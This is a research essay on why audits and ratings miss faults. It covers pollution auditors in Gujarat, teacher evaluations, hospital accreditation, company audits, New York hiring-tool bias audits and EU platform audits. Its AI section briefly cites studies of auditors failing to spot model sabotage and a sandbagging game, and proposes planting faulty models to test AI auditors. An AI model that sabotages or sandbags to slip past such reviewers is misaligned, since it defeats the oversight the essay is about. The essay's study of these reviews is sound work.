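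Some further evidence supports accuracy pay. Reported pollution in the treatment group fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, while reports in the control group stayed flat. Emissions probably didn't jump at that moment, so the auditors had probably become more candid. The researchers also reassigned plants among the auditors at the start of the year in which accuracy pay began, so accuracy pay may not explain the whole increase. The evidence for repeat checks is weaker. Auditors who had recently had one of their readings checked reported more accurately at control plants, perhaps because they realised that engineers might visit those plants too.

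Duflo and colleagues argue that the four changes depend on each other. An auditor whose work isn't checked can take a higher fee and still not measure anything. If auditors aren't randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency still brings them work, and if the fee is too low, even a randomly assigned auditor can't afford to do the job. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. These arguments are plausible, but the Gujarat experiment isn't evidence that any one of the four changes would work on its own.

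Evidence from other industries is less direct. In every audit market the researchers knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor, and they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This fits the Gujarat results, but the agencies had not been assigned at random.

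### More inspections with little effect

A regulator could instead keep the audit system as it is and inspect plants more often itself. The same researchers tested this in a second experiment, run alongside the first, on 960 plants, including the 473 in the audit study. They doubled the inspection rate for half of the plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Compliance rose only slightly.

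Among plants that didn't also receive a letter reminding them of the limits, 59.5% of readings were within the limit without extra inspections (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"*). With extra inspections, the share was about 2.5 points higher, close to the 2.7 points from the audit reform. But average pollution fell by only 0.02 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 in the audit experiment. The estimates are imprecise and come from different groups of plants, so the true difference could be much smaller. The reminder letter had no significant effect either.

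The researchers attribute the weak result to poor targeting. The regulator was already concentrating its own inspections on plants it suspected. The plants it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten visits a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. The extra visits were random, so they often went to plants with little to clean up and found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own visits did. In simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, but that figure depends on a model in which the regulator chooses its visits to reduce pollution as much as possible. Despite the regulator's better targeting, Duflo and colleagues judged its information about plants to be poor and thought better monitoring would reduce emissions.

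Inspections can have larger effects elsewhere. Hanna and Oliva (2010) found that American plants cut their air emissions by 15% on average after an inspection under the Clean Air Act. Their study compared records of inspections and emissions without assigning visits at random, so it doesn't show what would happen if inspectors visited more of the plants they normally skip.

Despite the Gujarat result, random inspections are still needed to estimate how common faults are. A regulator with a fixed number of visits will reduce more pollution by sending inspectors where it expects trouble, but the faults found on those visits will overstate the overall rate. Random selection also suited the repeat checks in the audit experiment, because an auditor who knew which readings the engineers would check could have measured only those.

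### Bias without an intention to deceive

Some auditors in Gujarat probably knew their figures were false. Other auditors may favour a client while sincerely believing they are being fair. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process "moral seduction", in which professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

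Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, first tested for bias in professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%. The difference is modest, but no real client or fee was involved. The auditors also had two reasons to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form mentioned "auditor independence and bias".

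The second experiment tested whether people could set such a bias aside if they were paid to. Members of the public acted as buyers and sellers of a company, or as agents advising them. After giving their public advice, the agents privately estimated what the company was worth, and earned a bonus if they came close to an expert panel's value of $14 million. Sellers' agents put it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew they might be biased but greatly underestimated by how much. Sellers' agents said their role had moved their estimate by $0.9 million, and buyers' agents said $0.1 million.

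How the agents were paid made no significant difference to these private estimates. Even agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing by favouring their side, were biased. A third experiment paid everyone a fixed fee and again found a large gap between the two sides. Agents who never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased, but the difference could be due to chance.

This seems to conflict with the Gujarat experiment, where auditors reported more honestly once their incentives changed. The results probably differ because the Gujarat auditors could earn their accuracy bonus by taking a measurement. The laboratory agents had nothing to measure, so a bonus for accuracy only encouraged them to try harder with a judgement that was already biased. Their bonus was also just $3, and they had been advocates for one side, which an auditor is not supposed to be. Still, the experiments suggest that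 central payment will remove less bias where an audit depends on judgement.

### How far the results apply to AI

The law in Gujarat set numerical limits, such as 150 milligrams of particulate matter per cubic metre, and engineers could remeasure the same chimney. Some AI evaluations can be rechecked in a similar way. If an auditor reports that a model refused 98 of 100 requests, another tester can send the same requests to the same version of the model and score the responses by the same rule. A much lower result would be good evidence that the first report was wrong.

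Many AI hazards have no agreed measure or legal limit. If an auditor concludes that a model has no hidden tendency to sabotage its developer, a second auditor can only offer another opinion. Redwood Research's auditors did little better than chance at recognising sabotage, so their opinions would be a poor standard for judging anyone else's. Paying auditors to agree with each other could make reviews worse, because two auditors who passed every model would always agree and both collect the bonus.

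Instead of repeating the measurement, a regulator could plant defects. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever commissions the monitoring secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. For AI, a regulator could occasionally give an auditor a model with a known fault and pay according to whether the auditor finds it. The regulator would also need to include clean models, or auditors could earn the bonus by reporting faults in every model. This would work only if auditors couldn't tell the test models from their ordinary assignments.

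However, better incentives don't give auditors skills they lack. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution but often had no reason to do it. The auditors in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game had no client to please, yet most of their first-round verdicts were wrong. Changing how such auditors are chosen and paid would make them more independent, but it wouldn't make their verdicts much more informative.

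The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that was known to penalize plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of the plants that filed audits. A truthful report on an AI system might change little if no authority has decided which findings would lead it to restrict the system's release.

Any plan to assign AI auditors at random also has to give them time to learn a developer's systems. For complex work of this kind, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor to the same company for more than a year. Longer assignments might make auditors more sympathetic to the developer, but in the third laboratory experiment, agents who had got to know their clients were not measurably more biased than those who had only exchanged paperwork.

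## Records of rating systems outside AI in which nearly everyone passes

Engineers using their own instruments showed how lenient Gujarat's auditors were. Few rating systems can be checked that well, but American schools, hospitals and audit firms all have some second source of information to compare with the official verdicts.

### Teachers

American teachers usually get their ratings from their own principal. For *The Widget Effect*, Weisberg, Sexton and colleagues (2009) collected these ratings from ten school districts. In the five districts with only two possible ratings, 9,829 of 9,876 ratings of tenured teachers (99.5%) were satisfactory. In the other five, which had more than two, 94% of teachers received one of the top two ratings and fewer than 1% were rated unsatisfactory.

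Yet 81% of administrators said that at least one tenured teacher in their school taught poorly. The two figures conflict less than they seem, because a principal with 40 teachers would say yes if only one of them were weak. If about 4% of all teachers were weak and they were spread randomly among schools of that size, 81% of schools would have at least one.

The estimate for Chicago is more direct. Teachers there identified 8% of their colleagues as poor performers, while 0.4% of ratings were unsatisfactory. Dividing the flagged share by the base rate, as for Gujarat's auditors, shows that the ratings caught at most 5% of poor performers. But Chicago had four grades, and 94% of ratings were "superior" or "excellent", so a principal who thought a teacher was weak may have signaled it with a "satisfactory". If both of the lower grades count as flags, the flagged share is 6.5% and the bound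 rises to 81%. An inflated scale can therefore still rank teachers well, and readers who know the local custom can adjust for it, but parents who don't know it would take "satisfactory" literally.

A review from the National Education Policy Center questions how far these findings generalise, because *The Widget Effect* leaves out details such as its sampling strategy and survey response rates.

Most states later introduced new evaluation systems with several grades, more frequent observation and, often, students' test results. For *Revisiting The Widget Effect* (2017), Kraft and Gilmour gathered ratings from 24 of these states. In the median state, 3% of teachers fell below Proficient, the passing grade. Kraft and Gilmour also surveyed evaluators, mostly principals and their deputies, in one large urban district. They asked each evaluator what share of teachers in their school belonged in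 each grade and what share would receive it, then compared the answers with the actual ratings.

| Share of teachers below Proficient | 2012/13 | 2014/15 |
|---|---|---|
| In the evaluators' own judgement | 27.1% | 19.1% |
| In the evaluators' forecast of the ratings | 23.6% | 13.0% |
| In the actual ratings | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Highest possible sensitivity | 24% | 33% |

The last row uses the evaluators' own estimate of the share of teachers who were weak. If that estimate was right, the 2014/15 ratings caught at most 33% of weak teachers (6.3/19.1). They could have caught every weak teacher only if the evaluators had overestimated the number of weak teachers threefold. Even if only weak teachers received low ratings, 14% of those rated Proficient or better were weak, compared with 19% of all teachers, so a good rating was only slight evidence that a teacher was not weak.

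The same evaluators produced both the estimates and the ratings, so the two aren't independent. A principal can misjudge a teacher, so the estimates are uncertain evidence of how many teachers were weak. They are better evidence of why the ratings missed so many, because they show that evaluators passed teachers they believed were weak. The auditors in Redwood Research's study, by contrast, often couldn't recognise sabotage at all. Both problems can occur together. For example, if principals notice 80% of weak teachers and report a third of those, they catch about 27%.

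Evaluators also underestimated their own leniency. In the first year, the share of low ratings was 17 percentage points below their forecast. By the third year, the gap had shrunk to about 7 points because they had lowered their forecast, while the ratings had hardly changed. Kraft and Gilmour take this as a sign that the obstacles to low ratings were lasting, not just early difficulties with the new system.

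The ratings barely changed over the same period, although the share of teachers whom evaluators considered weak fell by 8 percentage points. Teaching may have improved, weak teachers may have left, or evaluators may have relaxed their standards. The two surveys also covered somewhat different schools, although Kraft and Gilmour found similar patterns in the 34 schools that appeared in both.

A rating that nearly every teacher receives can't predict much about students' results. In Denver schools that missed their yearly progress targets, more than 98% of tenured teachers received the higher of the two possible ratings. Weisberg and colleagues acknowledge that teachers aren't solely responsible for a failing school. Reforms to teacher evaluation didn't clearly help students. Dee, James and Wyckoff (2021) cite a RAND study of three districts and four groups of charter schools in which new evaluations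 did not improve student achievement, though the schools had not fully implemented them.

Some states gave many more low ratings than others. New Mexico rated 28.7% of its teachers below Proficient, while Hawaii rated 1% or fewer. Kraft and Gilmour argue that differences in teaching alone can't explain this gap. They also cite research finding that fewer teachers pass when comparisons of students' test results count for more and classroom observation counts for less. New Mexico's high share of low ratings doesn't show that it identified the right teachers.

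### Hospitals

To receive payments from Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, a hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions. Either a state agency or a private accreditor can inspect the hospital to confirm that it does. According to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), an annual review by the agency that runs Medicare, 82% of participating hospitals used an accreditor in the 2021 fiscal year. Accreditors inspected hospitals 1,186 times that year and denied accreditation 21 times, a pass rate of about 98%.

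The 98% pass rate combines 93 initial surveys with 1,093 renewals. An accreditor that finds a serious deficiency on an initial survey must deny accreditation until the hospital corrects it. If all 21 denials came from initial surveys, 23% of those surveys ended in denial. The pass rate may therefore be much lower than 98% for new applicants and higher for renewals.

CMS says that accreditors sometimes grade a deficiency as less serious than their own notes justify, which could make the number of denials misleadingly low. To check the accreditors' work, state inspectors have traditionally resurveyed a sample of facilities within 60 days. CMS then calculates a "disparity rate", the share of sampled facilities where the state found a serious deficiency and the accreditor found nothing comparable.

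An accreditor can have a low disparity rate and still miss most failing facilities. In a hypothetical example from the regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, state inspectors find serious deficiencies at 60 of 200 facilities, and the accreditor finds comparable ones at 22 of those 60. The disparity rate divides the 38 facilities the accreditor missed by all 200, which gives 19%. The accreditor's sensitivity is 22/60, or 37%, so it missed nearly two-thirds of the failing facilities. If only 38 of the 200 had failed and the accreditor had missed all of them, the disparity rate would still be 19%.

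Follow-up checks within 60 days of an accreditor's visit have found faults that the accreditor missed. Plunkett writes in *2020 Report to Congress* that these mostly concerned the physical environment, fire safety, infection control and patients' rights. Some may have appeared after the accreditor's visit, but a building is unlikely to become a fire hazard that quickly.

CMS suspended the repeat surveys in March 2020 because of the pandemic and conducted none in fiscal year 2021. It has also tried having observers accompany the accreditors' inspectors and score their work, and resumed doing so in 2024. An observer can notice careless work, but inspectors may be more careful than usual when they know someone is watching. An observed visit also doesn't produce a separate set of findings, so it can't reveal a fault that both the inspector and the observer miss.

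CMS's own grades for accreditors had a similar weakness. It scored them on matters such as whether their letters to hospitals contained the required information. The scores were nearly perfect, and CMS retired several measures because scores on them were consistently high. In 2020 it recognised that the measures were administrative and didn't assess how well accreditors judged compliance.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared patient outcomes at 3,337 accredited hospitals with those at about 1,060 hospitals that state agencies had reviewed. Crist reported for Reuters Health that records for more than 4.2 million patients showed no difference in death rates and only slightly fewer readmissions at accredited hospitals. This is weak evidence that private accreditation is better than state review. The study doesn't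 show whether either kind of review helps patients, because it didn't compare hospitals that passed with hospitals that failed or were never reviewed.

The choice of accreditor doesn't seem to matter much for patients either. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) compares hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor, with those accredited by a competitor, DNV. It reports a significant difference on only one of 24 outcomes, deaths from heart failure, where the Joint Commission's hospitals did better. At the usual threshold, about one of 24 comparisons would be significant by chance. In the 2021 fiscal year, DNV denied accreditation after 13 of 167 hospital surveys and the Joint Commission after 4 of 913. A larger share of DNV's surveys were initial ones, which may explain part of the difference, but its higher denial rate doesn't appear to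 go with better results for patients.

Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objects that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. He points out that 135 of 170 studies favoured accreditation or certification and only four were negative. This count gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones, and well-run hospitals may gain accreditation more easily.

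Patients may learn more from detailed scores than from a pass. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, describes American and Danish studies in which hospitals that met more of the accreditation standards had lower death rates. Other studies found no such relationship. If the positive results are right, inspectors collected useful information that was lost when they reduced it to a single verdict.

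### Company audits

Inspectors of American company audits have found faults far more often. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. In 2023 it found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected, up from 40% the year before, according to a letter to the regulator published by Senator Warren's office (2024). The latest rate for all firms is 39%, for 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

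A serious deficiency means that the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The company's accounts may still be correct. Senators Warren and Whitehouse confused an unsupported opinion with incorrect accounts when they wrote that investors essentially faced a coin flip over whether to trust an audit.

The 46% also doesn't describe audits in general. According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025), the PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms once every three years. Within a firm, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026), inspectors select audits largely by risk and choose some at random. As with targeted inspections in Gujarat, the 46% therefore probably overstates the overall rate.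 Separate figures for the random sample would give a better estimate.

Audit firms argue that their work is better than the deficiency rates suggest, because companies rarely have to restate their accounts over severe errors (Sloan, 2024, *The accounting crisis everybody seems to ignore*). That is some evidence that most deficient audits don't miss a serious error. But a restatement requires somebody to discover the error, and a poor audit makes discovery less likely, so restatements could be rare even if many deficient audits missed serious errors.

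### Why reviewers give few low grades

Kraft and Gilmour interviewed 24 principals in the district they studied, and 14 said lack of time was the most common reason for not giving a low rating. Each teacher rated below Proficient needed a detailed improvement plan and two to four unannounced observations. One principal said he passed some teachers in areas where they needed improvement because he was already working with two or three weaker ones. The number of low ratings therefore depended partly on how many improvement plans a principal could manage.

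Low ratings also cause conflict. Six principals said it was hard to tell teachers that their work wasn't good enough, and one described teachers crying. None admitted to passing a teacher to avoid such a conversation, but several said that other principals avoided difficult conversations. Another principal avoided giving a low overall rating because she expected the union to get involved and the teacher to stop listening to her advice. She thought she could help the teacher more by giving a higher rating.

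Kraft and Gilmour found stronger evidence that serious consequences discourage low ratings. Evaluators in the district gave a provisional rating midway through the cycle and a final one near the end. They gave "needs improvement" twice as often in the provisional ratings, when less was at stake. Some teachers probably improved in between, but based on the interviews, Kraft and Gilmour attributed most of the difference to the consequences of the final rating.

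One of *The Widget Effect*'s main recommendations was that ratings should influence pay, tenure and dismissal. Weisberg and colleagues thought principals wouldn't evaluate teachers carefully unless the results mattered. They may be right, but a principal who knows that a low rating could end a teacher's career also has a stronger reason not to give one. Weisberg and colleagues partly anticipated this problem, and recommended easier ways for weak teachers to leave without a formal dismissal.

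Raters also consider the consequences of a low grade. Two principals hesitated to dismiss weak teachers because the district might send worse replacements. One had removed a bad mathematics teacher and received a worse one. Passing the first teacher would have been sensible for the principal, although the rating would have been wrong.

A hospital that dislikes its accreditor can switch to another or choose state inspection. In 2021, CMS had approved four accreditors for ordinary hospitals, and 904 health facilities of all kinds voluntarily withdrew from accreditation, about three times as many as accreditors rejected. CMS doesn't say how many withdrew to avoid a bad result, so these figures show that leaving is common but not that it makes accreditors lenient. The Gujarat experiment, in which auditors stopped depending on the plants for work, is better evidence of that effect.

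Standards can also drift until the top grade means little. In Weisberg and colleagues' survey, 24% of administrators said that their district's highest rating described a teacher who was only effective or somewhat effective. If most teachers expect the top grade, an ordinary teacher may take the second-best one as criticism, which would make inflation hard for one principal to reverse. However, the survey covers only one point in time. Demonstrating drift would require applying a fixed standard to teachers' work from different years.

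PCAOB inspectors face fewer of these pressures. Finding faults is their job, and an audit firm can't choose a different regulator. The consequences of their findings are also usually mild. Inspectors found deficiencies in nearly every BDO audit they examined in 2023, yet the firm kept its licence, and the PCAOB's fine for an earlier audit was $2 million. The tougher penalties that Warren and Whitehouse wanted could make inspectors more reluctant to report serious deficiencies, if inspectors respond to consequences as principals do.

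### Repairs that a pass rate hides

A review that few people fail may still do good, because people prepare for it or correct faults before the final decision. For example, a hospital that fails its initial survey must correct the deficiencies and undergo another survey to gain accreditation.

*Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* studied newly accredited South Korean hospitals and found that deaths within 30 days of admission for heart attack and stroke fell significantly after accreditation. Hospitals that met the criteria for patient care also had lower death rates than those that didn't. But the main comparison is between the same hospitals before and after accreditation, so better treatments introduced during those years could also explain some of the fall.

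Schools also deal with weak teachers in ways that the ratings don't show. Several principals who had begun dismissing weak teachers said that such teachers often left before the process ended. One principal gave a passing grade to a teacher who wasn't going to work out, in return for her agreement to leave. This solved the school's problem quickly, but the next school to consider hiring her would see no warning in her record.

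Defenders of the reforms also argue that the share of low ratings is the wrong thing to measure. One argument in Education Next's *Why Reforming Teacher Evaluation Has — and Hasn’t — Succeeded* is that new grades such as "exemplary" start useful conversations about how good teachers can become better. That helps professional development, but it matters less for a safety review, where the purpose is to identify the subjects that perform worst.

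In the third year of the system in Kraft and Gilmour's district, evaluators still considered 19% of teachers to be below Proficient, so deterrence and early repairs can't explain most of the missing low ratings. The reforms may have reduced that share, but the final ratings still didn't show most of the weakness that evaluators saw.

The PCAOB's latest results are harder to interpret. The Big Four firms, which audit nearly all of America's largest companies, had a combined deficiency rate of 12% in 2020, 26% in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. PwC had 64 audits inspected in 2025, and if the other three each had a similar number inspected, the latest fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Either the firms improved or the inspections became less demanding.

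Some of the improvement is probably real. Inspectors found deficiencies in almost half of the EY audits they examined for 2022. The firm then began an in-depth review of its practice, and its deficiency rate was 5% in 2025. PwC's rate was about 9% in both years. If inspectors had become more lenient with all four firms, PwC's rate should have fallen too, unless its audits became worse at the same time.

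There are also reasons to doubt the reported improvement. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the trend since 2022 would have led to a rate of 17%, about twice the one reported. The PCAOB had published a staff study to explain the previous year's smaller improvement, but it did not explain this one. Its chair had left in July 2025, and Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* describes the board and inspection programme behind the new reports as mostly reconstituted. According to Canadian Accountant, the regulator's budget fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%.

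Enforcement slowed as well. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed cases about audits in 2025 before the chair left and only five afterwards. Enforcement is separate from inspection, however, and inspectors were still reporting serious deficiencies at other firms. The next two largest, BDO and Grant Thornton, had deficiency rates of 34% and 33% in 2025, though these had also fallen, from over 50% in 2023.

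Firms can also improve their results by learning in advance what inspectors will look at. Sloan recounts that former PCAOB officials leaked confidential inspection plans to KPMG, allegedly to help it cheat. There is no evidence that this happened in 2025.

The PCAOB could find out how much of the fall is real by having the same inspectors review a random sample of Big Four audits from 2023 and 2025, with dates and firms' names removed where possible. If the inspectors applied the same standard to both years and found far fewer deficiencies in the 2025 audits, that would mean the firms had improved. If they found similar deficiency rates, that would mean the fall came more from changes in the inspections than from changes in the audits.

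## Records of AI audit regimes and published assessments

PCAOB inspectors check whether an auditor's evidence supports the audit opinion. Few reviews of AI systems are rechecked this way, so researchers mostly study the published reports. From these they can learn what standard a reviewer applied, what data the reviewer had and, occasionally, that a bad result was very unlikely. Because the reports can't establish whether the systems were in fact safe or fair, counting passes and failures doesn't reveal how many faults the reviewers missed.

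### Bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It requires employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check them for bias every year, and to publish a summary of the results. The audit compares how applicants of different sexes and races fare. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each rate by the highest one gives the impact ratio, which is 1 for men and 0.8 for women. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

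American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other laws against discrimination would still apply. A bias audit is therefore closer to a measurement than to a verdict, although some auditors also state whether a tool passes. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor who reported that tools had "passed" various standards, and found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

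Published audit results look better when one counts individual impact ratios than when one counts audits with at least one low ratio. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, found 13 different audit reports in late 2023, and only nine of their 386 impact ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. These figures needn't conflict. The 13 reports averaged about 30 ratios, and if 2.3% of ratios are low and scattered at random, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will include at least one low ratio.

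A low ratio can also arise by chance. Suppose a tool selects half of all applicants and treats every group alike. A group of 50 applicants still has a 6% chance of a selection rate below 0.4, which gives a ratio below 0.8 against a large group selected at exactly 0.5. An audit with ten such groups would show at least one low ratio 46% of the time. Neither the 53% nor the 2% measures the share of tools that discriminate.

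Some of the audits could not have detected bias. When an auditor doesn't have enough records of real applicants, the law allows "test data", which 16% of the audit reports used. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores will be about equal for every group, whatever the tool does to real applicants.

Real records can have a similar problem, because auditors may pool data from several employers who use the same tool. An employer can then publish an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring, even if its cut-off differs from the other employers'. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and these reports probably include results from the same analyses.

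Missing data makes the ratios even less certain. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those applicants out. Suppose the example above had 20 more applicants of unknown sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/120 and their impact ratio 0.67. If the tool had advanced all 20, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that gave the necessary numbers and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

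### Employers who decide whether the law applies

Published audits are also a selected sample, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether they need an audit. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same tool can have different obligations, depending on how they describe their hiring process.

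Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to look for audits as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 that had posted an audit report and 13 that had posted the required notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

Wright and colleagues don't conclude that the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. These employers may have no such tool, or may have decided that their tool isn't covered. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers who comply but can't tell how many of the others are breaking the law.

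An employer with a bad result has a good reason not to publish it. The researchers calculate that fines for breaking Local Law 144 come to at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. People in the industry also told them that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with two ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the published ratios are better than those of the tools in use.

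The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and New York State's comptroller later reviewed its work. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says the review covered July 2023 to June 2025. DCI also conducts bias audits, including the HireVue audits with repeated results. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, and the comptroller's team found 17 potential cases that the department had missed. If all 17 are real, the department caught one of 18 cases, or about 6%.

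DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews. The comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when employers had neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Those are the employers a regulator most needs to find. The comptroller was checking whether companies followed the rules on audits and notices, so the findings don't show how many of the tools were biased.

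### A regime in which nearly everyone fails

The audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) seem to have the opposite problem. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year. The audits cover the whole service, from its terms and conditions to the recommender systems that choose what users see. The auditor rates compliance with each legal obligation as positive, positive with comments or negative, or declines to reach a conclusion, and then gives an overall opinion on the service.

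KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it has a stake in the comparison. The 2024 counts below are calculated from its percentages.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments overall | 1 | 1 |
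| Positive overall | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

Auditors under this regime do find fault, even though the platforms choose and pay them. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* notes that every first-round report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions.

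The overall opinions are harsh mainly because auditors must give a whole service a negative opinion if they reach a negative conclusion on any one obligation. Google reports that its five audited services, which had about 70 obligations each, complied with 331 of 352 obligations, or 94%. If a service had a 1% chance of failing each of 70 obligations, independently of the others, it would get a negative opinion half the time. At 6%, the average failure rate for 2025, it would get one 99% of the time.

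Of the 21 services that received an overall opinion in 2025, 19 received a negative one. A negative opinion therefore gives little information about a service, which can get one for a single late notice or for a dozen serious breaches. The conclusions on individual obligations are more useful, because the share of positive ones ranged from 35% for one service to 100% for another.

Platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to contest the decision. This duty is fairly easy to check, and auditors found the most fault with how platforms met it, giving a negative conclusion in 43% of the 2025 audit reports. They found much less fault with how platforms met the duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to public health or civic debate. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that of the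 19 services in the first round, only X got a negative conclusion on these duties. Auditors declined to conclude on four services, and the other 14 did well. Albert also found that auditors mostly checked whether the platform had a documented process, and seldom whether its assessment was right, so these results may not mean that platforms are better at assessing risks than at sending notices.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that Facebook's auditor, EY, agreed with Facebook's parent company, Meta, not to give opinions on how to interpret the law. EY used the legal text as its audit criteria and added Meta's own definitions where there were any. The law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Meta had defined "frequently" as seven violations in a year. An auditor who accepts that definition can find that Facebook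 fails to apply it, but cannot find that the threshold is too high.

Holznagel thinks auditors should interpret the law themselves, and accepts that this would make audits more subjective. Two auditors might then disagree about the same platform, but a platform could fail for setting itself a low standard.

The auditors said least about the recommender systems, the part of these services most relevant to AI. In its report on YouTube, EY stated that it gave no opinion or assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in other reports. EY did inspect YouTube's code to check that the main parameters matched the public description, but a recommender can match its description exactly and still promote harmful videos.

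### Withheld conclusions and a change of auditor

Most auditors declined to reach a conclusion on a platform's compliance with a duty when the European Commission was already investigating it. They argued that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. Albert suspects they also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel sees no legal basis for omitting these conclusions, and points out that auditors said the platforms had cooperated fully.

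The three percentages for single obligations add up to 100, so they must leave out the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. The Commission often had grounds for suspicion about those obligations, so leaving them out probably makes the results look better.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, reached conclusions despite the investigation, finding that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. Since FTI audited no other platform in that round, the reports don't show whether X was worse than other platforms or FTI was stricter than other auditors. Having two auditors examine the same platform would help separate these explanations.

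The following year, X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks and hired a new auditor, BDO, which reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. According to KPMG, all the conclusions BDO did reach on single obligations were positive or positive with comments. X may have improved in other areas, but since it had refused to make FTI's changes on systemic risks, the change of auditor probably better explains why those negative conclusions disappeared. Albert notes that only one other platform, AliExpress, changed auditors between the rounds.

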